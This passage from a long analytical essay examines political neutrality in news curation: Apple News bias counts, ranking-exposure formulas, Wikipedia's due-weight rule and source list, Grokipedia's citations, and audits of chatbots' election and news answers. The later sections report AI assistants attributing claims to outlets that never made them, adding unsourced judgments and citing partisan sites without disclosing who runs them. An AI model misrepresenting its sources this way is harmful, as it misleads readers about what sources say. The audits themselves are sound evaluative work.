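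A count of the outlets featured in Apple News also depends on which outlets are eligible. The New York Times stopped participating in 2020, so its absence is not evidence of the editors' preferences. CJR's *Apple News is excluding local newsrooms from its coveted traffic bump* (2019) reports that Apple covered a court ruling in Oregon with an article from The Hill, a national outlet. The Oregonian had the story first, but not in the format Apple required.

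None of these proportional baselines easily explains a complete absence. Even if right-leaning outlets had published only 2% of the suitable stories, about 12 of the 620 should have been theirs. Quality might explain it. Apple says its editors vet stories for quality and accuracy, and if they judged the available conservative coverage to be worse, their selections would be imbalanced without any political motive. MRC treats the overlap between featured outlets and those with high reliability ratings as further evidence of bias. But editors who care about reliability would produce the same overlap, so MRC's argument depends on whether the ratings themselves are slanted.

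### Exposure by position

MRC's count gives the first story of the day the same weight as the twentieth. Researchers who study rankings usually assume that attention falls with position, and a common formula gives rank *j* a weight of

*v*(*j*) = 1/log₂(1 + *j*)

The top story gets a weight of 1 and the twentieth about 0.23. A single right-leaning story makes up 5% of a list of 20 by count, but its share of exposure is 14% in first place and 3% in last place.

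Two sides can therefore have equal counts but unequal exposure. Take four stories in the order left, right, left, right. Their weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, so the left gets 1.5 out of 2.562, or about 59%. Even the most equal order, which puts left-leaning stories first and last, gives a split of 56% to 44%. These numbers depend on the formula. If attention fell as 1/*j* instead, the alternating list would give the left 64%. Apple could replace the formula with data on what its users look at.

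Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, deal with this problem by letting a system vary the order at random. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that story *i* appears at rank *j*, its expected exposure is

*E*(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

A group's exposure is the average over its stories. One can then require equal exposure for two groups, *E*(A) = *E*(B), or exposure in proportion to their average relevance *U*:

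*E*(A)/*U*(A) = *E*(B)/*U*(B)

Showing the alternating list half the time and its mirror image the other half satisfies the rule of equal exposure. But if the left-leaning stories are on average 1.41 times as relevant as the right-leaning ones, the original list, with its 59% to 41% split, satisfies the proportional rule and the equal mixture violates it. The formulas make the choice between the two rules explicit, but someone still has to choose. The formulas also require a measure of relevance, and clicks are a poor one because people click more on whatever is at the top.

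Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the proportional rule to individual items over time. No single ranking can give every item its fair share, so they add up the attention each item *i* receives over many rankings (*A*ᵢ) and compare it with the item's total relevance (*R*ᵢ). The ratio *A*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ should be the same for every item. Most news stories are stale within a day, so Apple News would do better to apply this to outlets. An outlet that lost out on Monday could move up on Tuesday, provided it had a relevant story. If Monday was election day, though, the extra exposure on Tuesday might not make up for the loss.

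Weighting stories by position can't change MRC's result for January, because an outlet with no stories has no exposure whatever the weights. It would matter for the rest of the year, when the few right-leaning stories could have been at the top or the bottom of the list.

### Diversity and theories of democracy

A feed can be balanced between left and right and still draw on only a few outlets. CJR's *Apple News UK editors rely on six outlets* (2018) reports that six publishers supplied over three-quarters of the app's Top Stories in Britain. Researchers have therefore tried to define more precisely what a diverse selection of news is for.

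In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that what a recommender should do depends on one's theory of democracy. On a liberal theory, it should help people pursue their own interests, so a heavily personalized feed is acceptable. On a participatory theory, it should give citizens a shared picture of society, with views represented roughly as they occur. On a deliberative theory, it should give opposing arguments equal room and present them calmly. On a critical theory, it should give extra room to voices that usually go unheard.

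Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2022) turned these ideas into measurements in *RADio*. They compare the distribution of some feature in the recommendations, *P*, with a reference distribution, *Q*. Each story counts according to its position, so that

*P*(*x*) = total weight of the stories in category *x* / total weight of all the stories

The distance between the two distributions can be measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, this is

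JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ *P*(*x*) log₂[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σₓ *Q*(*x*) log₂[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)]

The metric is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. What it measures depends on the feature and reference chosen. It measures personalization when it compares the topics a reader gets with those the reader chose before, audience fragmentation when it compares two readers' feeds, and representation when it compares the viewpoints in a feed with those in the available articles.

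The divergence depends heavily on the choice of *Q*. If position is ignored, MRC's totals for the year were 71% left, 28% center and 1% right. The divergence from equal thirds is about 0.19. Against a hypothetical pool of articles that is 60% left, 35% center and 5% right, it is about 0.015, less than a tenth as large. A deliberative theory might favor equal shares and a participatory one a proportional *Q*, so people who agree on every label and count can still disagree about how far Apple News is from the mix it should have.

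It is also unclear how much a more diverse selection changes readers' views. CJR describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Curtis Bram, who surveyed more than 1,200 subscribers to Ground News, an app that labels stories by the political slant of the outlets covering them. The subscribers read four stories that one side of the media had largely ignored. Three of the stories changed nobody's views, but one, about the Biden administration limiting the entry of Cuban refugees, made Republican subscribers more supportive of admitting refugees. These readers had already chosen an app for comparing the two sides, so people who simply open the news app on their iPhone may respond differently.

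## Wikipedia's due-weight rule and chatbots that cite partisan sites

Apple News has no published rule for how much of its front page each side should get, so its critics used their own. Wikipedia, by contrast, has a written "neutral point of view" policy that gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, a standard called due weight. The policy doesn't require equal space for the left and right or follow public opinion. AI assistants also have to decide how much space to give each view when they combine several web pages into one answer. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, they often relied on partisan sites that looked like local newspapers.

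### The policy as a specification

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires its volunteer editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. They must attribute opinions to the people who hold them and state uncontested facts without wording that makes them sound disputed. If reliable sources disagree about a fact, editors attribute each version as they would an opinion.

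Attribution alone doesn't make an article neutral. The policy gives the example of a sentence saying that, according to Simon Wiesenthal, the Holocaust was a program of extermination, but that David Irving disputes this. Both attributions are accurate, but naming one person for each view creates a false balance, because nearly all historians agree with Wiesenthal.

A Wikipedia article can give a view too much weight through the number of words it spends on it, the level of detail, a prominent position or the choice of pictures. Editors usually leave out the views of tiny minorities except in articles about those views, so the article on Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth.

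Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered a rough test in 2003. It should be easy to support a majority view from standard reference works and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. A view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true. Due weight therefore depends on published opinion, so Wikipedia will be wrong whenever its reliable sources are. That may be a reasonable compromise for an encyclopedia whose editors can't judge the evidence in every field.

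The policy doesn't specify how small a minority must be before editors can ignore it, or how to measure prominence. But deciding which sources count as reliable is a larger judgment.

### How editors rate sources

Since 2018, editors have kept a list of sources whose reliability they discuss repeatedly. It has five main ratings: generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should almost never cite the source) and blacklisted (software blocks links to it, usually because of spam). Editors debate a source on a public noticeboard, sometimes for months, and the archived discussions show how they reached each rating.

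A rating can apply to only some subjects. In 2010 editors judged Fox News politically biased but generally reliable. By June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on politics and science, but not on other subjects. That same month, after a discussion among 120 editors, they rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still generally reliable on other matters.

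Although the list isn't a strict ban, Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source.

### The complaint that the list carries the slant

Critics say the list tilts Wikipedia to the left before anyone starts writing. Suppose 20 outlets cover a new voter ID law, ten mainly as an obstacle to voting and ten mainly as protection against fraud. If all 20 count as reliable, due weight gives each view half the space. If the list excludes six outlets from the second group, the split becomes 10 to 4 and the first view gets 71% of the space, even if editors follow the rest of the policy perfectly.

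Some of the ratings look lopsided. Editors rate CNN, The Guardian and the left-wing magazine The Nation as generally reliable, the conservative National Review as only marginally reliable, and The Daily Wire and The Federalist as generally unreliable. They have also deprecated Newsmax and The Daily Caller. MRC, the group that counted Apple News stories, calls the list a blacklist of conservative media.

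Studies have also found evidence of slant in the articles. In 2014 the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared Wikipedia's political articles with Encyclopaedia Britannica's and found that Wikipedia's leaned more toward the Democrats, especially if few people had revised them. In 2024 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia tended to associate public figures on the right with more negative sentiment. Neither result isolates the effect of the source list. Editors' politics or real differences between the people described could produce the same pattern.

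Wikipedia's defenders reply that bias and reliability are different. The policy allows biased sources, and the list rates The Wall Street Journal and Britain's Daily Telegraph, both with conservative opinion pages, as generally reliable. The list also deprecates left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. When editors banned most uses of the Daily Mail in 2017, Wales said the newspaper ran stories that "simply aren't true". The Times of London suspected that the editors disliked the Mail's opinions.

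The reply is right in principle, but editors may still apply the distinction unevenly. The presence of a few left-wing sites among the deprecated ones doesn't rule that out, and the conservative exclusions don't prove bias, since one standard can produce unequal results, as with Gmail's filter. The public archive helps by letting critics read and contest the reasons for a rating, but the most important evidence is how often each outlet gets things wrong.

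### Grokipedia's choice of sources

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by his company's AI model, on October 27, 2025, after calling Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles with Wikipedia's. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia, but did the study independently.) The study found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia, but that the citations differed considerably.

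| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable on Wikipedia's list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted by Wikipedia | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 on an outside scale | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows partly measure compliance with Wikipedia's own rules, so Wikipedia was bound to do well. The outside scale, which combines several expert ratings of news sites, is a fairer test, and Wikipedia still does better on it. It isn't a fully independent check, though, because a critic who thinks Wikipedia's editors lean left may think the same of the experts.

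Judgments about the most extreme sites depend less on whose ratings one accepts. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are a tiny share of millions of citations, but they suggest that Grokipedia had no firm minimum standard for sources.

Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia cites more scholarship than Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited domains and two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared citations in 1,000 matched pairs of articles and found the opposite. In history and society, for example, academic sources made up 14% of citations in the average Grokipedia article and 36% in the average Wikipedia article. The second measure is more informative, because the top hundred domains supply only about a quarter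 of Grokipedia's citations and under a third of Wikipedia's, and counting them would miss scholarship spread over many journals and publishers.

These results may be out of date. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* notes that all the earlier studies examined Grokipedia version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2. In two studies of political framing that it summarizes, both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning frames, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia, so changing the sources didn't reverse the political slant.

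Grokipedia's process is also harder to inspect than Wikipedia's. *LLMpedia* (2026) points out that Grokipedia's makers haven't disclosed how they build it. The study found traces of search-tool commands in one published article, which suggests that the model retrieves documents as it writes, and another article that merged three people into one. Grokipedia readers can see which sources an article cites, but they can't look up why a source was allowed, as they can on Wikipedia.

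### Partisan sites in election answers

Most AI assistants also lack a public list of approved sources. In its published guidelines, OpenAI asks its models for "evidence-based information from reliable sources", with emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. This resembles due weight, but the quoted instruction leaves the model to determine which sources are reliable.

In September 2026 the rating company NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers to questions about the midterms. The prompts involved twelve partisan sites that present themselves as local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer noted that a site it cited was partisan.

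The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). That difference is probably real, but the ranking in between means little. Copilot's 54.2% and Gemini's 41.7%, for example, are only three answers apart. The prompts involved particular sites, so the audit doesn't estimate how often an ordinary voter would encounter one of them.

Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media, a progressive network, runs The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. Neither site's name shows its political affiliation. A genuine local outlet, the Juneau Independent, had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

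Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A chatbot that cited sources in proportion to their number would therefore cite left-leaning sites more often even if it had no bias toward them. But a political group could then gain influence just by publishing more. Wikipedia's policy prevents this by requiring editors to assess the reliability of sources before counting them.

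NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and its own analysts wrote the audit. MRC disputes NewsGuard's ratings. That dispute matters less for findings anyone can check, such as whether an answer links to The Alaska Independent and mentions its owner, than for the choice of sites and prompts, which gave NewsGuard more room to shape the result.

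Sometimes it is hard to find out who owns a site. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes the California Courier, which says on Facebook that its mission is transparency but doesn't name its owner on its website. Neither the Courier nor the Lincoln Club, a conservative group previously linked to similar sites, answered questions about the Courier's origins. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT picked them up, while Google's products avoided promoting them. So a system can keep such sites out of its answers even when their owners are unknown.

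A site can have too much influence without being partisan. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site is a tiny operation that uses AI agents to compile information on thousands of candidates, and its founder hoped that chatbots would use it. If the agents summarize a newspaper article and a chatbot cites both the article and the summary, the answer appears to have two independent sources but has only one.

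### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better in a test of propaganda that NPR, the US public radio network, ran with NewsGuard. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

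On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyze the premise or its sources accurately and reach the right conclusion.

NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge the story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard favors search engines, because one good link was enough to pass, even though a reader might never click it. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, though overall they debunked the stories most of the time. Google's summaries usually succeeded and Bing's usually failed, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions.

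Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. If the questions are rare, that limits what the test can show about everyday use. The point about context and links has some merit, but a correction near the end of an answer may come too late. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, wrongly attributed it to the magazine Le Point, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

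The chatbots' success doesn't seem to come from avoiding state media, since they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines did. In one answer, ChatGPT questioned figures for a petition in Taiwan because they seemed to come from Chinese state media. An assistant can therefore cite a propaganda outlet and still inform the reader, if it explains what the outlet is.

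This is harder when there is little else to cite. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Breaking news is one such case. The day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims.

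NPR's test was in English, but the language of the question can matter too. According to NewsGuard's *Reports*, leading chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Wikipedia has a similar problem because editors of each language edition judge sources separately, and the Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. If a rule simply follows the sources available in a language, a government that controls the press can influence the results.

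### Which sources assistants prefer

Assistants also have their own preferences among news outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* asked models to choose among labeled news articles and found that most of them favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the labels without changing the articles shifted the choices noticeably. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

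*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measured preferences in live searches for products, scholarship and accommodation. All 12 models it tested favored some sources and avoided others. Of 144 pairings of a model with a frequently appearing source, 110 showed a clear preference for or against the source, with typical effects of 15 to 18 percentage points. The models largely shared these preferences, and for 10 of the 12 sources, no model favored the source while another avoided it. The study didn't cover news, but if news preferences are as widely shared, a disfavored outlet won't benefit much when users switch to another assistant.

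Some of the political lean in AI answers may come from the search engines that supply the articles. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier research in which Google tended to show more left-leaning outlets, whatever the user's politics, and a few popular outlets received most of the attention. Search engines can't explain the results of the label-swapping experiment, because the articles stayed the same.

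This doesn't show that the models are biased against conservatives. A model that has learned which outlets make fewer mistakes should consider an outlet's name when it can't check a story. But it might have learned the outlets' political reputations instead. Each model in effect has its own version of Wikipedia's source list, but there is no noticeboard where people can dispute the ratings.

### A test for each part of the rule

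A system that bases its neutrality on the reliability of sources needs a rule for rating sources, a rule for weighting the views in them, and disclosure of who is behind each source. It can fail on any one of these while doing well on the other two.

To test the ratings, an auditor could draw factual claims at random from each outlet, remove the outlet's name and have a politically mixed panel check them. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet make equally many errors but get different ratings, something other than accuracy is affecting them. The test would take a lot of work, because an 80% chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one requires about 430 claims per outlet. The panel would also have to decide how to weigh a serious fabrication against a misspelled name. For an AI model with no published ratings, the auditor could infer them by swapping the outlets' names, then compare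 the ratings of outlets that the panel had found equally accurate.

The weighting rule can take the form of an equation. Give each source *s* a reliability weight *r*ₛ between 0 and 1. The share of space due to a view *v* is then

due share of *v* = (sum of *r*ₛ over the sources that support *v*) / (sum of *r*ₛ over all the sources)

In the voter ID example, the view that the law is an obstacle gets 50% of the space if all 20 outlets have a weight of 1. It gets 71% if six outlets on the other side have a weight of 0, and 10/17, or 59%, if those six have a weight of one half. An auditor could recompute the share under several source lists, as with the weights in a search ranking. The equation is simpler than Wikipedia's policy because it treats each source as supporting one view and measures only the amount of space.

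To test whether an assistant follows such a rule, the auditor could invent a dispute, so that the model can't answer from memory, and supply ten articles from equally reliable outlets. If eight articles support one explanation, that explanation should get about 80% of the space. If the auditor then changes two of the eight to support the other explanation, the first explanation's share should fall to about 60%. The auditor could also add ten near-copies of one article, all from the same network. The answer should barely change, because copies add no independent support. Networks of partisan sites could easily manipulate an assistant that failed this last check.

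To test disclosure, the auditor needs a set of sites whose owners reporters have already identified. The auditor then counts how often answers that rely on these sites name the owner in the text, where readers will see it without following a link. In NewsGuard's audit, one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site disclosed the partisanship. The auditor should also include independent local papers, to see how often the assistant wrongly calls them partisan, and compare both kinds of error for left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

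Assistants would make fewer disputable judgments if they disclosed who owns a site instead of giving it a label such as "partisan". People can argue about whether The Alaska Navigator deserves that label, but much less about whether One Nation is behind it. If no owner is known, as with the California Courier, the assistant can say that the site doesn't identify one.

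## Broadcasters' impartiality rules applied to AI assistants

The Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, requires television and radio news to show "due impartiality". This legal duty resembles Wikipedia's due-weight rule but takes more than the sources into account. The code doesn't cover newspapers or AI assistants, so it can only serve as a model for them.

Ofcom's *Guidance notes section five* (2025) defines impartiality as not taking sides. The word "due" means that impartiality must suit the program's subject and type, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or represent every argument. What is due also depends on the type of channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. The impartiality section of the BBC's editorial guidelines, *Section 2*, uses much the same definition.

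A report on a proposed tax on sugary drinks should probably include both manufacturers and health campaigners, but a report that sugar causes tooth decay doesn't need to include someone who denies it. Ofcom's code requires broadcasters to include a suitably wide range of significant views on the most important political controversies. The BBC's 2019 guidelines said that due impartiality doesn't mean absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from basic democratic principles such as the right to vote.

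Parts of this model are hard to transfer to an AI assistant. The code often allows a series of programs to achieve impartiality together, so a broadcaster can label one program as a personal view and broadcast a reply the following week. Someone who asks an assistant about the sugar tax may never ask again, so the single answer has to be impartial by itself. Ofcom also judges broadcasts that anyone could have heard, usually after a complaint, whereas an assistant gives millions of answers, most of which only the user sees.

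### False balance in climate coverage

*Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) provides the best-known evidence of false balance in the news. It examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution. Only about 6% presented the human contribution alone, and a similar share mostly cast doubt on it.

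Whether an evenly divided article was misleading depends on what scientists knew when it appeared. An article on the causes of global warming that was split this way would have been much more misleading in 2002 than in 1990. In 1990 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, said natural variability could account for much of the warming observed until then. By 2001 it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

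This kind of false balance later became less common. *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (McAllister et al., 2021) examined 4,856 newspaper articles from five countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that 90% represented the science accurately.

In 2011 the BBC's governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review of the broadcaster's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. Jones praised the coverage overall but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention.

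In August 2017 the BBC's *Today* radio program interviewed Al Gore about climate change and then Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister who had founded a think tank critical of climate policy. Lawson falsely said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. In April 2018 Ofcom ruled that the BBC had broken the code by not challenging him sufficiently. The relevant rule requires both due accuracy and due impartiality, and Ofcom found a breach only of due accuracy, so the BBC was free to interview Lawson as long as somebody corrected him.

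Later that year the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include outright climate change deniers to be impartial. It still allowed skeptics in debates about how severe the effects would be or what governments should do. The distinction matters because agreement that humans are warming the planet doesn't determine who should pay to stop it.

A broadcaster that follows expert opinion will sometimes be wrong along with the experts. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, suspected a bacterium. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Under due impartiality, a program about new medical research could have presented their idea as promising but unproven. Giving it half of a program on treating ulcers would have been hard to justify at the time.

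### What balanced reports do to readers

Experiments suggest that balanced reports affect how much readers think experts agree. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different articles about the claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read an article with arguments on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided.

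In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists believe that humans are causing global warming. Some then saw a chart putting the figure at 97%, and their estimates rose by about 20 percentage points. Others saw only a petition that claimed more than 31,000 signatures from American scientists who disagreed, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. Among people who saw the chart and then the petition, the average estimate barely changed. Adding a warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the chart's effect, and a more detailed warning about the petition preserved almost two-thirds.

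The petition was persuasive misinformation, so its effect may be larger than that of a quotation from one dissenting scientist. But even mild disagreement can obscure a consensus. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many economists on a panel had taken each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse than those who saw only the counts at distinguishing questions on which the panel nearly all agreed from those on which it was split.

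An AI assistant may therefore still create false balance if it states that 97% of scientists agree and then gives each side a paragraph. It would do better to explain why most scientists reject the minority view, or to leave that view out if the user didn't ask about it.

### Objectivity as a ritual and as a method

In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman gave an influential explanation of why journalists rely on balance, even though it can mislead. In one of her examples, a senator says that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. A reporter can't check this before the deadline, but can accurately report that the senator said it and quote an official who says the opposite. Readers still can't tell who is right, but the reporter has followed a procedure that editors recognize as objective and that offers some protection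 from critics and libel suits. Tuchman also described how reporters use quotation marks to distance themselves from a claim and add supporting facts to make a story look objective.

The press critic Jay Rosen argues that journalists try to win trust by presenting themselves as having no viewpoint, partly to defend themselves against accusations of bias. He calls this the "view from nowhere", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and thinks journalists would earn more trust by telling readers what their viewpoint is. But audiences may not want this. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), which summarizes an international survey by the Reuters Institute, reports that support for the ideal of impartial news remains high.

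Defenders of objectivity reply that it never required journalists to have no views. In *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue that the term originally referred to a consistent way of testing information, which journalists needed because they had biases. They trace the idea to Walter Lippmann. In 1920, he and Charles Merz examined the New York Times' coverage of the Russian Revolution and found that the newspaper had reported 91 times in two years that the Bolshevik government had fallen or was about to. They thought reporters' and editors' hopes had shaped the coverage. Since journalists can't avoid having hopes, Lippmann and Merz proposed better training and stricter standards of evidence.

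This defense explains what went wrong in both Tuchman's example and the Lawson interview. Checking the temperature record can expose a false statement about temperatures in a way that quoting someone who disagrees can't. The defense is less successful at settling what to check, because a newsroom that investigates only one party's statements could get every fact right and still be partial.

Defining objectivity as a method lets auditors assess an AI assistant without determining whether its language model has opinions. They can check whether the claims in its answers are true and whether the cited sources support them. But an assistant can also produce quotations, attributions and links that make an answer look objective when nobody has checked the claims or the sources.

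### How broadcasters tested four assistants

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, noticed AI answers with what it called "ceremonial citations", which suggested thorough research but didn't support the claims when checked.

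The broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked each assistant the same 30 questions from real searches, including who the pope was and whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible. 271 journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions and exclude answers to questions on local topics.

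The journalists looked for problems of five kinds:

- accuracy, including whether quotations matched the source;
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources supported the claims;
- opinion presented as fact, or attributed to the wrong person;
- editorializing, when the assistant added a judgment that the source didn't contain; and
- missing context, including relevant points of view that a non-expert would need.

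They rated a problem "significant" if it had a material effect on the answer, which for accuracy meant that it could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least one problem, significant or not. In 20% of answers, there was a significant problem with accuracy or quotations, which the table shows separately.

| Answers with a significant problem | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
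|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 45% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Quotations (answers with quotations only) | 12% | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Context | 14% | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorializing (answers using the broadcaster's content only) | 6% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 11% |

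Gemini did poorly overall mainly because of its sourcing. It had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy of the four assistants, although it was the worst at quotations. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had a significant problem.

The results for context show that an answer can mislead even when its figures come from a real source. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analyzed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Copilot cited an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but included only one of the two sides.

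### Editorializing and impartiality

Editorializing is the criterion closest to political neutrality. The journalists found 141 significant cases among the 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use their organization's content. ChatGPT, for example, told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, and attributed this to RTBF, which hadn't used either word. Perplexity called the tariff formula "politically motivated", a description that wasn't in either of the two articles it cited from Germany's ZDF.

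This criterion mostly measures faithfulness, which is how accurately a summary reflects its source without adding anything. Faithfulness is easier to check than impartiality because the journalist can compare the answer with the article. But a faithful summary of a one-sided article will also be one-sided. If the assistant adds a missing opposing view, the summary becomes less faithful and possibly more impartial.

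The study also didn't record which political side the added judgments favored, so the 6% figure can't show whether an assistant leaned left or right. An assistant that made 10 unflattering additions about the left and 10 about the right would have the same score as one that made all 20 about the right.

Some of the examples also depend on what counts as fact and what counts as judgment. Gemini told Germany's ARD that it was "crucial" to limit global warming and that slowing climate change required rapidly cutting emissions to zero. The evaluators objected because Gemini attributed these statements to ARD's news program without linking to any article. "Crucial" is a value judgment, but scientists broadly agree that warming won't stop until carbon dioxide emissions fall to about net zero, and due impartiality wouldn't require an assistant to present that finding as one opinion among several.

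The EBU addresses false balance in a separate guide for developers and newsrooms, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Under the toolkit, assistants should give the points of view that users need and convey how certain each statement is. Both requirements are sensible, but neither determines which points of view users need, so a journalist has to decide that for each question, as producers do under Ofcom's code.

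### What the 45% figure means

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states in its headline that assistants do this 45% of the time. That is misleading, because the 45% includes answers whose only significant problem was a missing link. Of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy, which is a more relevant figure.

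The broadcasters' prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster as a source, which may also have increased the sourcing problems. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as attributing information to Radio France while linking to another organization or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the request for a particular broadcaster. Few users add such a request, so Gemini's 72% may overstate how often ordinary users would encounter sourcing problems. Still, 42% of its answers had no direct link to a source, which is a serious fault however the user words the question.

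The test was easy in other ways. The questions were not designed to trick the assistants, and the broadcasters chose ones that many of them had covered. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites removed the blocks for the test. Because the organizers had to agree on the questions early, few were about fast-moving stories.

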